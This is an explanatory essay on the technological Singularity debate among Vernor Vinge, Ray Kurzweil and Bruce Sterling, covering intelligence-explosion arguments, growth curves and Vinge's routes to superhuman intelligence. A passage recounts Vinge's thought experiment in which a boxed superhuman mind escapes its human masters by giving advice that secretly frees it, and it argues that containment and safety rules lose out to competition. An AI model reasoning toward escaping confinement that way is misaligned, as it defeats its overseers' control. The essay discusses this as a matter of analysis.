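# Will there be a technological Singularity? The arguments of Vernor Vinge, Ray Kurzweil and Bruce Sterling

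## What the word means and who the three writers are

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical transition in which greater-than-human intelligence begins to drive progress, and after which human affairs change too deeply for present models to describe. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, published the idea in 1983. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, later supported it with graphs and gave it a date. Bruce Sterling, another novelist, argued that it will not happen. The dispute is now more than forty years old, and much of it arises because people use the word for at least three different things.

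All three men spoke in the same lecture series, the Long Now Foundation's public seminars in San Francisco. The foundation exists to encourage long-term thinking, and the Singularity is an awkward subject for it because nobody can usefully plan for centuries if the world becomes unrecognisable within a few decades. Sterling (2004), in *The Singularity*, dismissed the idea as "an end-of-history notion" and remarked that it was almost 2005 and the world was still intelligible. Fifteen months later, Kurzweil presented *Kurzweil's Law* (2005) to an audience of 650, showing graph after graph of exponential growth, from computer chips to gene sequencing. In February 2007 Vinge, who had made the term famous, used *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* (2007) to describe futures without one, though he still thought a Singularity within a few decades was the most likely outcome.

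Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University. According to *In Memoriam*, the obituary by the writers' association SFWA, he won five Hugo Awards, which are among the best-known prizes in science fiction. He died of Parkinson's disease on 20 March 2024, aged 79, as the trade magazine Locus reported in *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* (2024).

By his own account in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil decided at five to become an inventor, and at twelve he was gathering parts for computing devices from surplus shops in Manhattan. In the 1970s he concluded that most inventions fail because the timing is wrong, so an inventor has to design for the components and markets that will exist when the product is finished. He began to chart technology trends for this reason.

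Sterling is a novelist and journalist. He edited *Mirrorshades* (1986), the anthology that brought cyberpunk fiction to a wide readership, and wrote *The Difference Engine* with William Gibson. He attacked the idea of the Singularity but was friendly to Vinge, telling the Long Now audience that in science fiction it matters more to be "fruitfully mistaken than dully accurate".

### From von Neumann to Good

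"Singularity" is a mathematical term, and its earliest known use for human history goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, one of the founders of modern computing. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memoir published in 1958, his friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about how technology kept advancing faster and faster. It seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

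Kurzweil prints Ulam's one sentence on the matter as von Neumann's own words, but Ulam was summarising a conversation, and the phrase "essential singularity" may be Ulam's. In complex analysis, an essential singularity is a point near which a function approaches no limit, finite or infinite. If either man chose the phrase for its technical sense, it fits a loss of predictability better than growth to infinity. Vinge (1993) quoted the sentence in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, noting that it does not concern thinking machines and that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind.

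The thinking-machine part of the idea came from the statistician I. J. Good. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. If engineers could build that, they could build one with the intelligence of a human baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a little more. They would then teach the machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He guessed that this would all happen in 1978.

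His better-known version opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In it, Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, also wrote that the first one would most likely contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". The argument itself takes only a few lines. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, later spelled out a step that Good left to the reader, the fourth in this list:

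1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than any human can.
4. If humans designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it could design a machine better than itself.
5. The same holds for the machine it designs, and for the next, so the sequence runs away in an "intelligence explosion" and leaves human intelligence far behind.

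Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vinge includes this condition when he quotes Good, but Kurzweil and Chalmers both end the quotation just before it.

Most of the difficulty is in the last step. Even if each machine can improve on its predecessor, the improvements may shrink. If the first redesign adds 10 points to some measure of intelligence, the next adds 5, the next 2.5, and so on by halves, every machine is better than the one before, but the total gain never exceeds 20 points. An explosion needs improvements that do not shrink in this way. In 1962 Good considered a related possibility, a ceiling on machine intelligence. He guessed, rather than argued, that it was "odds on" that no such ceiling exists.

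Chalmers adds two conditions. Intelligence must be comparable between systems, or "more intelligent" means nothing. There must also be no "defeaters", his word for disasters, lack of motivation or deliberate prevention, any of which could stop machines from using an ability they have. The argument does not address whether anyone will build the first machine. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would do so in the twentieth century, but no one did.

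### Three things with one name

Vinge sees the Singularity above all as the arrival of superhuman intelligence, meaning a mind or system that surpasses humans in every intellectual and creative respect. It might be a computer, a network or an enhanced human. Progress then speeds up because something cleverer than people is doing the inventing. Superhumanity, he wrote in 1993, "is the essence of the Singularity", and without it people would get only a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorb.

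Kurzweil defines the Singularity mainly by speed, as a future period in which technological change is so rapid, and its impact so deep, that it transforms human life irreversibly. He bases this on his law of accelerating returns, the claim that evolutionary and technological processes speed up exponentially because each stage supplies tools for the next. In his account, this acceleration also produces superhuman intelligence, which then sustains it once unaided humans can no longer keep up.

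The word can also refer to a horizon, a date past which prediction fails. Vinge used this image in his first published piece on the subject, a column in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. In the passage that Singularity Weblog reproduces, he compares the coming transition to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Stewart Brand (1999) explains the physics behind the comparison in *The Singularity*, an essay for the Long Now Foundation. Light cannot escape from inside a black hole's event horizon, so an outside observer cannot see what happens there. Vinge had run into the problem of prediction while writing fiction. He complained in the column that a writer who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

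Sterling mostly criticizes the idea of the horizon and the sudden break in history that goes with it, so he treats the fact that the world was still intelligible in 2004 as evidence against them. His complaint about superhuman intelligence is that its believers never define "intelligence". He accepts that technical change is rapid, and he said Vinge's line about a glut of unabsorbed riches sounded like a great description of the present.

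A person can accept one of these ideas without accepting the others. By Ulam's account, von Neumann's view included accelerating change and a horizon we can't see past, but not superhuman minds. Kurzweil expects both acceleration and superhuman minds. He finds it "difficult, although not impossible" to see past the horizon, and spends much of a long book describing what he thinks lies beyond it. Someone else might expect superhuman machines but doubt that much would speed up, because running experiments, building factories and passing laws would still take time.

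The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), sorted Singularity believers into three schools along similar lines: accelerating change (Kurzweil), the event horizon (Vinge) and the intelligence explosion (Good and himself). He argued that the three ideas support one another in their modest forms but contradict one another in their strong forms. For example, a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099 assumes that the AI won't change the trend. But if nobody can foresee what a superior mind will do, the forecast is worthless, and if such a mind speeds up research, the predicted pace is too slow.

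The strong horizon claim looks like the weakest of these. Yudkowsky illustrates it with chess. To know where the computer Deep Blue would move, you must play at Deep Blue's level. That is true, but a beginner who cannot guess any of its moves can still predict who will win. Vinge himself did not hold to the strong version. In his 2007 talk he called the far side of the Singularity unknowable, but then said he expected the machines to be wise enough to keep humans around as a backup.

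The two believers also differ over how abrupt the change would be. A soft takeoff to superhuman intelligence lasts years or decades, and a hard takeoff lasts hours to months. Kurzweil told the Long Now audience that he expected a soft takeoff. Vinge wrote in 1993 that humans might see all the old rules thrown away "in the blink of an eye".

### Three curves

Much of the argument is about three shapes of growth. Each example below starts at a size of 1 and doubles, or very nearly doubles, in the first ten years.

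Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate. If x = 2^(t/10), with t in years, x grows by about 7% a year and doubles every decade for ever.

In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises with size. If size is x = 20/(20 − t), with t in years, the rate is 5% a year at the start, 10% when x reaches 2, and 20% when x reaches 4. The first doubling takes ten years, the second takes five, and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years.

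An S-curve starts out like an exponential, then levels off at a limit. With a limit of 1,000, the formula is x = 1000/(1 + 999 × 2^(−t/10)).

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 19 | 3.7 | 20 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 4 | infinite | 4 |
| 50 | 32 | – | 31 |
| 100 | 1,024 | – | 506 |
| 150 | 32,768 | – | 970 |

Only the hyperbolic column contains a singularity in the mathematical sense, a finite date at which the formula stops giving a finite answer. The exponential becomes enormous but has a finite value in every year. Kurzweil acknowledges that growth rates in his scenario "remain finite, although extraordinarily large", and says the rupture is only how things look to unenhanced humans. He illustrates the word with the function 1/x, which is a hyperbola, although his own law describes exponentials. He also finds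 cases where the exponent itself grows exponentially, but that curve never reaches infinity either. His curves therefore have no built-in date, so he has to choose a level of computing power and read off when the curve reaches it.

The mismatch has annoyed some mathematicians. One, in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2*, objected that the term implies something becoming infinite in finite time. The mathematician pointed out that a simple exponential could describe the explosion even if the whole Earth turned into uranium-235.

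Hyperbolic growth is nonetheless easy to produce in a mathematical model. Growth has to feed back on its own rate, but the feedback can be weak. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth in the models. Chalmers gives an example from Yudkowsky. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of work, and that the computers themselves now do the work. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one because the designers think twice as fast, and the next takes six months. The intervals add up to four years, by which point speed would be infinite. For this to happen, the time taken by the whole cycle of design and manufacture has to shrink towards zero. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a study from the research organisation Forethought, states the condition more generally: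 unless the time needed to go once around the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero, growth can be faster than exponential and still never reach infinity.

The best-known example of hyperbolic growth in real data is world population. In *Doomsday*, Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a hyperbola to historical population estimates, and it went to infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, noted that population was still ahead of the curve in 1994. It fell behind around 2000, according to *End of the world in 2026?*, which attributes this to the lack of any limit on resources in the model. Nothing in a finite world can grow to infinity, so the useful conclusion to draw from such a curve is that the pattern of growth will change before the predicted date.

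S-curves cause the opposite problem, because they look harmless to an optimist. In the table, the S-curve and the exponential differ by 3% after fifty years, less than the error in most historical data, but a century later the S-curve has almost stopped growing and the exponential is more than thirty times larger. Kurzweil's parable of exponential growth has this flaw. It warns people who think in straight lines that lily pads covering less than 1% of a lake need only seven more doublings to cover all of it, but the lily pads stop spreading once the lake is full. Yudkowsky recalls an old definition from the Extropians, an early group of transhumanists, that put the Singularity at this bend in the curve, when development is fastest and about to slow.

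Of the three writers, Kurzweil relies most on the shape of a curve. He dates the Singularity to 2045, according to the forum LessWrong. Vinge used a hardware trend to estimate a range of years for it, but his argument rests mainly on Good's feedback loop. Sterling mocked believers for trusting "a mathematician's smooth line on a 2D graph".

| | What he claims | By when | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
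| Vinge | Technology will create superhuman intelligence, and the human era will end soon after | He would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030 | The hardware trend, the number of possible routes, and an analogy with the rise of humans |
| Kurzweil | Exponential progress will merge people with machines of vastly greater intelligence | Machines pass for human in conversation by the end of the 2020s; Singularity in 2045 | Measured growth in information technology, extended forward |
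| Sterling | It is not coming: the idea is ill-defined, its symptoms are absent and nobody with power wants it | No date | The state of the world so far, and the fate of earlier end-of-history ideas |

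## 1983 to 1993: Vinge's argument from many routes

Vinge first published his argument in 1983, in his *Omni* column "First Word". He developed it in full ten years later, in a paper for a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute.

Good had already described how the runaway would go. Vinge added a reason to think somebody would start it, even if most attempts failed. He wrote that science could reach superhuman intelligence by several means, and that this was "another reason for having confidence that the event will occur".

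### Four routes and one trend

Vinge named four routes:

1. Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
2. A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhuman entity.
3. The connection between people and computers becomes so intimate that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
4. Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

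Only the first is an AI project in the usual sense. Vinge called the work on networks and interfaces intelligence amplification, or IA, which means raising human intellect through computers, networks or brain interfaces instead of building a separate mind. He had already written about the subject in his 1966 story "Bookworm, Run!", whose hero is a chimpanzee that experimenters have raised to human intelligence.

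Vinge forecast superhuman intelligence within thirty years, largely because computer hardware had improved at a remarkably steady rate for decades. Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years. So that nobody could accuse him of postponing his deadline, Vinge gave specific years, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

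He did not explain how he arrived at those years, but the paper contains a likely source. In August 1992 the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks, where participants argued about how much raw computing power a brain has. Most agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers would match it in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032, which is almost exactly Vinge's range.

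Two minorities at the workshop disagreed. One thought the largest computers of 1992 were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. The other suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believe, which could make the gap a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every eighteen months (an illustrative figure, not Vinge's), the smaller gap closes in about 15 years and the larger one in about 50, around 2042. Vinge thought that if the second group was right, there might never be a Singularity, because hardware progress would stall first.

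So 2005 to 2030 looks like a forecast of when the hardware would be ready. But elsewhere in the paper, Vinge says that writing the software will probably be tricky and involve many false starts, so self-aware machines will arrive only after hardware has become substantially more powerful than a brain. If he meant that, his window should start and end some years later than Moravec's, but it doesn't. Vinge kept the dates in notes he wrote in 2003 for a reprint of the paper, but he called the software problem the strongest argument against a Singularity (Vinge, 2013, *Technological Singularity*).

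To explain why superhuman minds would matter so much, Vinge compared their arrival with the rise of humans among the animals. Animals adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which works through trials in the real world. Humans can run trials in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Computers would run such mental trials much faster still, and the step from us to them would be as large as the step from animals to us. This comparison is thin evidence, because one earlier jump proves that jumps of this size can happen, but we can't work out the odds of the next one from a single case.

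### Why he thought nobody could stop it

Vinge wrote that if a Singularity can happen, it will, even if every government understands the threat and is in deadly fear of it. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. A country that forbids such advances only ensures that someone else gets them first.

The argument is most convincing when progress is treated as a series of small steps. Companies can keep buying slightly better software without anyone wanting a superhuman mind. The buyer benefits immediately, while the danger is years away and falls on everyone.

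It works much less well for the last step. If a government believes that the machine will escape its owner's control, it gains nothing by being first. In his 2003 notes, Vinge imagined two nation-states racing each other to superhuman power, with the equivalent of decades of espionage squeezed into the last few hours, and all human control surrendered to some very destructive goals. Two governments that foresaw this would have good reason to make a deal. But each would need some way to check that the other was keeping it, and Vinge's pessimism is more convincing on that point.

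The number of routes makes a ban harder still, because a law against AI would leave the others open. Vinge (2005) pointed out in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* that thousands of researchers were already working on intelligence amplification, including many who never thought about the Singularity. It is hard to imagine a law against making computers easier to use. But if all the routes depend on the same chips, a government that controlled the chip supply could slow them all at once.

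Vinge also doubted that a superhuman machine could be safely confined. The nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler agreed that superhuman intelligence was coming, but thought its owners could lock it up, examine what it produced and use the results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being shut in a house with only limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over a few years of your own time, he wrote, you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free. At that ratio, your masters would have about five minutes to notice a plan you had worked on for ten years.

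Vinge called a mind of this kind, human but much faster, *weakly* superhuman. A *strongly* superhuman mind would be better in some way that speed alone cannot supply. He found it hard to say what such a mind would be like, but to illustrate the difference he asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of living as a dog. He guessed that strongly superhuman minds would communicate at widely varying bandwidths, some far higher than speech or writing allows. They might copy and merge pieces of themselves, and grow or shrink to fit the problem at hand. He complained that most speculation about superintelligence dealt only with the weak kind.

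Vinge's prisoner is only weakly superhuman, so a stronger one should be harder to hold. But the example assumes that the masters act on its advice. They could study each message for a month first, or ignore any message they do not understand. That would make the machine safer but much less useful, and a rival who waited only a day would get ahead. Vinge made the same point about building rules into the machine, as in Isaac Asimov's robot stories. Rules strict enough to be safe would leave a machine clearly less able than one without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous models. His case against confinement therefore relies on his case against bans, and anything that restrains competition weakens both.

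Vinge still thought people could influence the Singularity. He wrote that even the largest avalanche starts with small things, and that those who start this one have some freedom to set the initial conditions. He admitted that it might not be clear which way to push.

### The easier road

Vinge thought intelligence amplification was very likely a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than pure AI. Evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans, and someone who builds on a human mind can keep those solutions. An AI designer, as he saw it, must first figure out what we really are and then build machines that are all of that.

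He believed that the process was well under way, since every improvement in our ability to find information and pass it on is in some sense an increase over natural intelligence. In 1993 he wrote that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get the maximum score on any existing written intelligence test. By this standard a library amplifies intelligence too. He doesn't say at what point a person with excellent tools becomes superhuman.

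Most of the research Vinge proposed was modest. He wanted network access that did not tie people to a desk, software to make teams more effective than their individual members, and decision-support programs that take guidance from their users as well as give it. He thought the internet was moving faster than anything else on his list and "may run us into the Singularity before anything else".

He also suggested letting teams of humans and computers into chess tournaments. Good had proposed such teams in 1965, as Vinge discovered when he reread Good in 2003. By then the former world champion Garry Kasparov was promoting matches between computer-assisted players. In chess, amplification was a stage on the way to machines playing alone, because programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little in ordinary play.

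The more radical proposals involved wiring computers into the nervous system. Vinge thought a link carrying as little as 100 bits per second would be of great use to stroke patients, and that it might not need precise placement, because the brain could learn to use it. A connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but surgeons would need to know the fine-scale architecture of vision and place an enormous web of electrodes with great precision. Adding the connection while preserving normal sight would be "vastly more intractable".

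This largely undermines his reason for calling IA easier, which was that nobody would have to understand the human brain before building on it. A fast connection requires that kind of understanding, while AI turned out to need less of it than he supposed. Engineers now train neural networks on huge amounts of data and get abilities that nobody designed or can fully explain. Vinge had glimpsed this possibility by 2003, when he wrote of biological models that might allow the "teaching" or "embryonic development" of machines.

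When Vinge began to write about IA, he hoped that amplified people would be safer than machines, but he gave up that hope in the same paper. An informal reviewer had told him that amplifying individuals would create a rather sinister elite. Humans also carry millions of years of evolutionary baggage that makes them treat competition as deadly, while a creature built from scratch might be much more benign. In his 2005 talk, Vinge repeated a joke by his friend Mike Gannis, who feared IA for this reason and said that if people were going to turn themselves into gods, the only person he would trust to go first was himself.

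Vinge still liked that people could take part in IA. If researchers amplified their own abilities as events sped up, they might keep up well enough to exert some control. He recommended plenty of public research, since nobody could ban secret military research, and wanted as many people as possible to share the benefits. Five years later he still said that extreme amplification would not be especially safe if it came abruptly, because humans are "naturally bloody-minded", but that it might also come gradually.

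Both sides of the comparison were guesses. Vinge knew a good deal about human aggression but nothing about the motives of machines that did not exist. The AI that engineers later built is also not from scratch in his sense, because it learns from an enormous body of human writing, which includes expressions of bloody-mindedness.

### What the extra routes are worth

Vinge kept revising the list. Vinge (2008) gave five scenarios in *Signs of the singularity*, an essay for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* reproduces them and reports that he thought any of them could happen by 2030. The new one was "Digital Gaia", which he had mentioned only in passing in 1993. In this scenario, a network of tiny processors embedded in everyday objects becomes effective enough to count as a superhuman being.

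| Route | 1993 | 2005 | 2008 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Networks and their users | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human-computer interfaces | Yes | Yes, as a form of IA | Yes | Yes |
| Biological enhancement | Yes | Yes, as a form of IA | Yes | Not listed |
| Embedded devices (Digital Gaia) | In passing | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Vinge made the argument from breadth more prominent as his list changed. In notes for a talk at an AI conference, he estimated that the projects on the list involved hundreds of thousands of serious researchers, many of whom did not know they were part of the enterprise (Vinge, 2010). He now called the range of projects "one of the strongest arguments for the likelihood of the Singularity".

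The argument's strength depends on whether the routes can fail separately. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are five routes and each has a 20% chance of success.

If each of the five routes has a 0.8 probability of failing and the routes are independent, all five fail with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 67%. The argument from breadth is strongest in this case, because at least one route will probably succeed even though each is unlikely to.

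Now suppose that every route needs computer hardware to keep improving, that there is a 50% chance it will, and that if it does, each route independently has a 40% chance of success. Each route still has a 20% chance overall. But the chance that at least one of the five succeeds is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁵), or 46%. However many routes Vinge lists, this chance cannot exceed 50%, because they all fail if hardware stops improving.

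In the most extreme case, the routes either all succeed or all fail, perhaps because they all depend on one unsolved problem about minds. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 20%, the same as for a single route.

| Invented case | Chance for each route | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent routes | 20% | 67% |
| All need continued hardware growth | 20% | 46% |
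| All stand or fall together | 20% | 20% |

Vinge's own text favours the middle case over the first. In 1993 he wrote that the first three routes depend "in large part" on improvements in hardware. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a slightly changed version of the paper, omits "in large part". Ten years later he added that the biological route also depends on hardware, indirectly. So by his own account, every route on the original list depends on the same hardware trend that he used to get his dates.

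There is also no natural way to count routes. Vinge listed interfaces and biology as separate items in 1993 but as two forms of one item in 2005. If the routes are independent, adding a sixth with a 20% chance of success would raise the chance that at least one succeeds from 67% to 74%, so an optimist could raise the estimate just by splitting an entry in two.

The routes can also help one another, which supports Vinge's argument. He expected advances in AI to find uses in IA and vice versa, and in 2010 he described the developments as concurrent and interacting. Such help raises each route's chance of success, whereas a shared condition only makes the routes more likely to fail together. The internet, for example, gathered the text that today's language models learn from, although as far as anyone can tell it has not become an intelligent entity itself.

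Since 1993 AI has advanced far more than Vinge's other routes to superhuman intelligence, though it does not yet pass his test for it. Brain implants are mostly experimental aids for patients, and no drug or gene therapy makes healthy people much cleverer.

In one way this supports Vinge's argument from many routes. In 1993 he favoured intelligence amplification and the internet. He misjudged which route would lead, but this did little harm to his forecast because it did not depend on a single route.

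But a forecaster who believed only in AI would have had no reason to list other routes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI had a 60% chance all along and the other four routes had 5% each, independently. The chance of at least one success is again 67%, but the other four add only seven points. The chance that AI alone succeeds is 49%, compared with 8% if all five had equal chances. So if AI alone does succeed, that result will favor the unequal odds over the equal ones by a factor of about six.

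The second set of odds looks better in hindsight than it should, because nobody knew in 1993 which route to give the 60% to. If each of the five routes was equally likely to get it, the chance of AI succeeding alone drops to 11%, which is hardly better than 8%. AI's lead is therefore weak evidence about how the odds were spread, and Vinge was right not to rely on one guess. But his longer lists added less than they seemed to. AI's success also cannot show that the routes were independent of hardware, because hardware never stalled.

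By 2010 Vinge was also asking what would happen if most or all of the approaches succeeded. He had come to think that the Cambrian explosion, when a great variety of complex new life forms appeared about half a billion years ago, might be a better comparison than the rise of humans. The explosion took millions of years, but he thought the coming decades might bring as much variety. A major question for him was whether the first new kinds of mind would block the rest.

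### How unknowable is the other side?

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to have Vinge's idea properly examined. He explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about it tended to wander too widely to test any one point. He invited 34 people to comment, 13 did, and Vinge answered them. Two weeks of open discussion followed on the Extropians' email list.

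In his answers, Vinge reduced his position to two points: that the creation of superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for another few years, and that it would lead to forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

The second point is much milder than his language in 1993, when he wrote that science-fiction writers were running into "an opaque wall across the future". It was also the one under attack. Vinge remarked that most people he talked to doubted that anyone could build a machine mind equal to a human one, but this group mostly accepted that it was possible and objected to his claim that superhumans would be unknowable.

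Hanson argued that a creature with human-level understanding could also understand higher levels, at least in a general way and perhaps slowly. He complained that the word "unknowable" had stopped many clever people from thinking past a certain point. Some of Vinge's fans criticized others for trying, and Hanson asked Vinge to rebuke those fans.

Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument". His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view, close to Hanson's, increasingly plausible. On this view, the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a person. Beneath it, vast numbers of unconscious processes would sort and combine information, so it would seem much like a human with extraordinarily good intuition. He took the model from Marvin Minsky, the AI pioneer who described the mind as a society of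 simpler agents. Vinge conceded that we can imagine such a being fairly well, because most of what goes on in our own minds is unconscious too.

Vinge had also once suggested that a post-Singularity world might achieve any goal that humans could state and objectively measure, but he accepted the physicist Michael Nielsen's examples of clear goals that would remain out of reach. These examples matter because if some limits bind even superhumans, we can know something about their world in advance. Vinge also agreed that the word "singularity" had a weakness, because it suggests that something becomes infinite, which he had never meant.

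Vinge stopped short of rebuking the fans. He said that he liked to speculate about superhumans himself, and that if the transition turned out to be slow, doing so would be "a matter of life and death". That only makes sense if some of the speculation can be right, so in practice he had given up the strong claim, though intuitively he still believed it.

The reply mostly satisfied Hanson on this point, and he moved on to timing. Hanson (1998) wrote in *Singularity* that most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants might build superhuman machines and an unimaginable world, given a billion years. Vinge expected the machines within a few decades, and the unimaginable world within a few years of that. He allowed that the change might be slower, which Hanson thought was reasonable, but in Hanson's view he still needed an analysis to support the fast version.

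In support, Vinge offered his old comparison of natural selection, human thought and computer simulation, each much faster than the last. Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up as the processors involved get faster, and he saw two problems. Progress accelerated greatly over the hundred thousand years before the twentieth century, though human brains got no faster. Then computer processors became enormously faster during the twentieth century, but progress, measured, for example, by world economic growth, hardly accelerated.

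The first objection shows only that other things besides processor speed can accelerate progress. The second is harder to answer. Vinge could reply that his claim was about machines that choose their own calculations, whereas the computers of the time ran calculations chosen by people, who were as slow as ever. That reply defends the claim, but it also means the steady improvement of hardware up to 1998 was no evidence for it.

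## 1999 to 2005: Kurzweil's argument from exponential growth

Hanson wanted an analysis that would justify Vinge's short timetable. Kurzweil had spent the 1990s collecting the kind of data such an analysis needs, long series of figures on the price and speed of information technology. He described the future he expected in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He gave the general theory in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), and much of that essay reappears in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

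His argument has five steps:

1. Evolution, whether of living things or of technology, builds each stage with the products of the last, so it speeds up exponentially.
2. Any one method eventually reaches its limit, but another then takes over, so the overall growth continues.
3. Computer hardware will therefore match the human brain, at a price of $1,000, in about 2020.
4. Brain scanning improves in the same way and will supply the software by the late 2020s.
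5. People will merge with the machines, and the intelligence of this joint civilisation will keep multiplying until, in 2045, unenhanced humans can no longer follow what is happening.

### Evolution that speeds itself up

Biological and technological evolution have both produced things that made further evolution faster. DNA gave living things a reliable record of what had worked. Once the basic animal body plans existed, natural selection could act mainly on organs such as the brain. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but by 2005 they were using each generation of computers to design the next.

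Spending creates a second feedback loop, because companies spend more on improving a technology as it gets cheaper and more useful. Kurzweil saw this in his own speech-recognition business, where he could sell the previous version for perhaps a quarter the price of the current one and could not even give away the version before that. Some competitors that fell behind went out of business. Vinge had made the same point about competition between countries.

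Kurzweil plots the time between successive major events in history to show that the acceleration began long before computers. About two billion years separate the origin of life from the first complex cells, but only fourteen years separate the personal computer from the World Wide Web. Readers might suspect him of picking events to fit the curve, so he also plots fifteen lists from other thinkers and reference works, including Carl Sagan and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The physicist Theodore Modis condensed most of these lists into 28 clusters of events. The trend appears every time, though the compilers could all share a bias toward recent events.

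Kurzweil is less clear about what is supposed to be growing. In the book he says it is "order", which he defines as information that fits a purpose. For living things the purpose is survival, and for technology he suggests that economic success might serve as a measure. But his graphs all plot other quantities, such as calculations per dollar, and these grow at very different speeds. He says the power of information technology doubles about every year, and the general rate of innovation every ten years. An economy that grows at 3.5% a year, which he thought the Federal Reserve treated as a speed limit, doubles in twenty years. The law of accelerating returns doesn't predict any of these rates, so he has to measure each one and assume that it will continue or improve.

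### One method after another

The best-known of these trends is Moore's law, but Kurzweil prefers to track calculations per second per dollar. That measure gives credit for better chip design as well as smaller transistors, and it also applies to machines that had no transistors at all. Kurzweil plotted 49 machines from across the twentieth century and found five successive methods, or "paradigms", of computing:

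| Method | His example |
|---|---|
| Electromechanical parts | Calculating machines for the 1890 US census |
| Relays | A British codebreaking machine of the Second World War |
| Vacuum tubes | The computer with which CBS predicted Eisenhower's election |
| Transistors | Machines for the first space launches |
| Integrated circuits | The personal computer on which he dictated the essay |

On a logarithmic graph, exponential growth makes a straight line. Kurzweil's line curves upwards because the doubling time got shorter. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Moore's law covers only the last of the five methods, so he could predict that it would end by 2019 without giving up his forecast.

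Each method follows an S-curve. As it levels off, researchers put more money into alternatives, and usually one of them already has a small market. In the 1950s engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could shrink them no further. By then transistors were selling well in portable radios, and computer makers switched to them. Kurzweil expected the sixth method to be three-dimensional circuits, perhaps built from carbon nanotubes.

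This is a good description of how computing moved from one technology to the next, but it rests on four transitions in one industry. Kurzweil's more general defence is that an evolutionary process doesn't run out of resources the way rabbits in Australia run out of food. It needs only its own accumulated order and a varied environment that keeps providing new options. He accepts that physics sets a limit, which the book puts at about 10⁴² calculations per second for a cool one-kilogram computer, or ten million billion times his estimate for all human brains combined. That leaves plenty of room to improve on today's machines, but it doesn't guarantee that engineers will find the next method before the current one stops improving.

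Kurzweil also admits an exception in transport, which he writes has reached a plateau. He explains that video meetings and electronic documents now do much of what travel used to do, and he expects nanotechnology to restart progress in transport. The explanation may be right, but it narrows the law considerably, to information technology and whatever other industries later become information technology.

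### Predictable totals from unpredictable projects

In *A singularity q + a*, Kurzweil (2005) argues that a whole industry can be forecast decades ahead even though nobody can tell which company or product will succeed. He compares the industry to a gas. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, but the laws of thermodynamics predict the temperature and pressure of the whole gas very well. Similarly, he says, thousands of unpredictable projects add up to a smooth trend.

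Kurzweil's 2005 talk at the Long Now Foundation was mostly evidence for this. One graph showed US revenue from online commerce growing smoothly through the dot-com boom and crash of around 2000. Share prices soared and then collapsed, but people kept buying more online. Over dinner afterwards, he predicted that strict American rules on stem-cell research would not slow the field's breakthroughs either, because scientists had so many ways around them, including working abroad.

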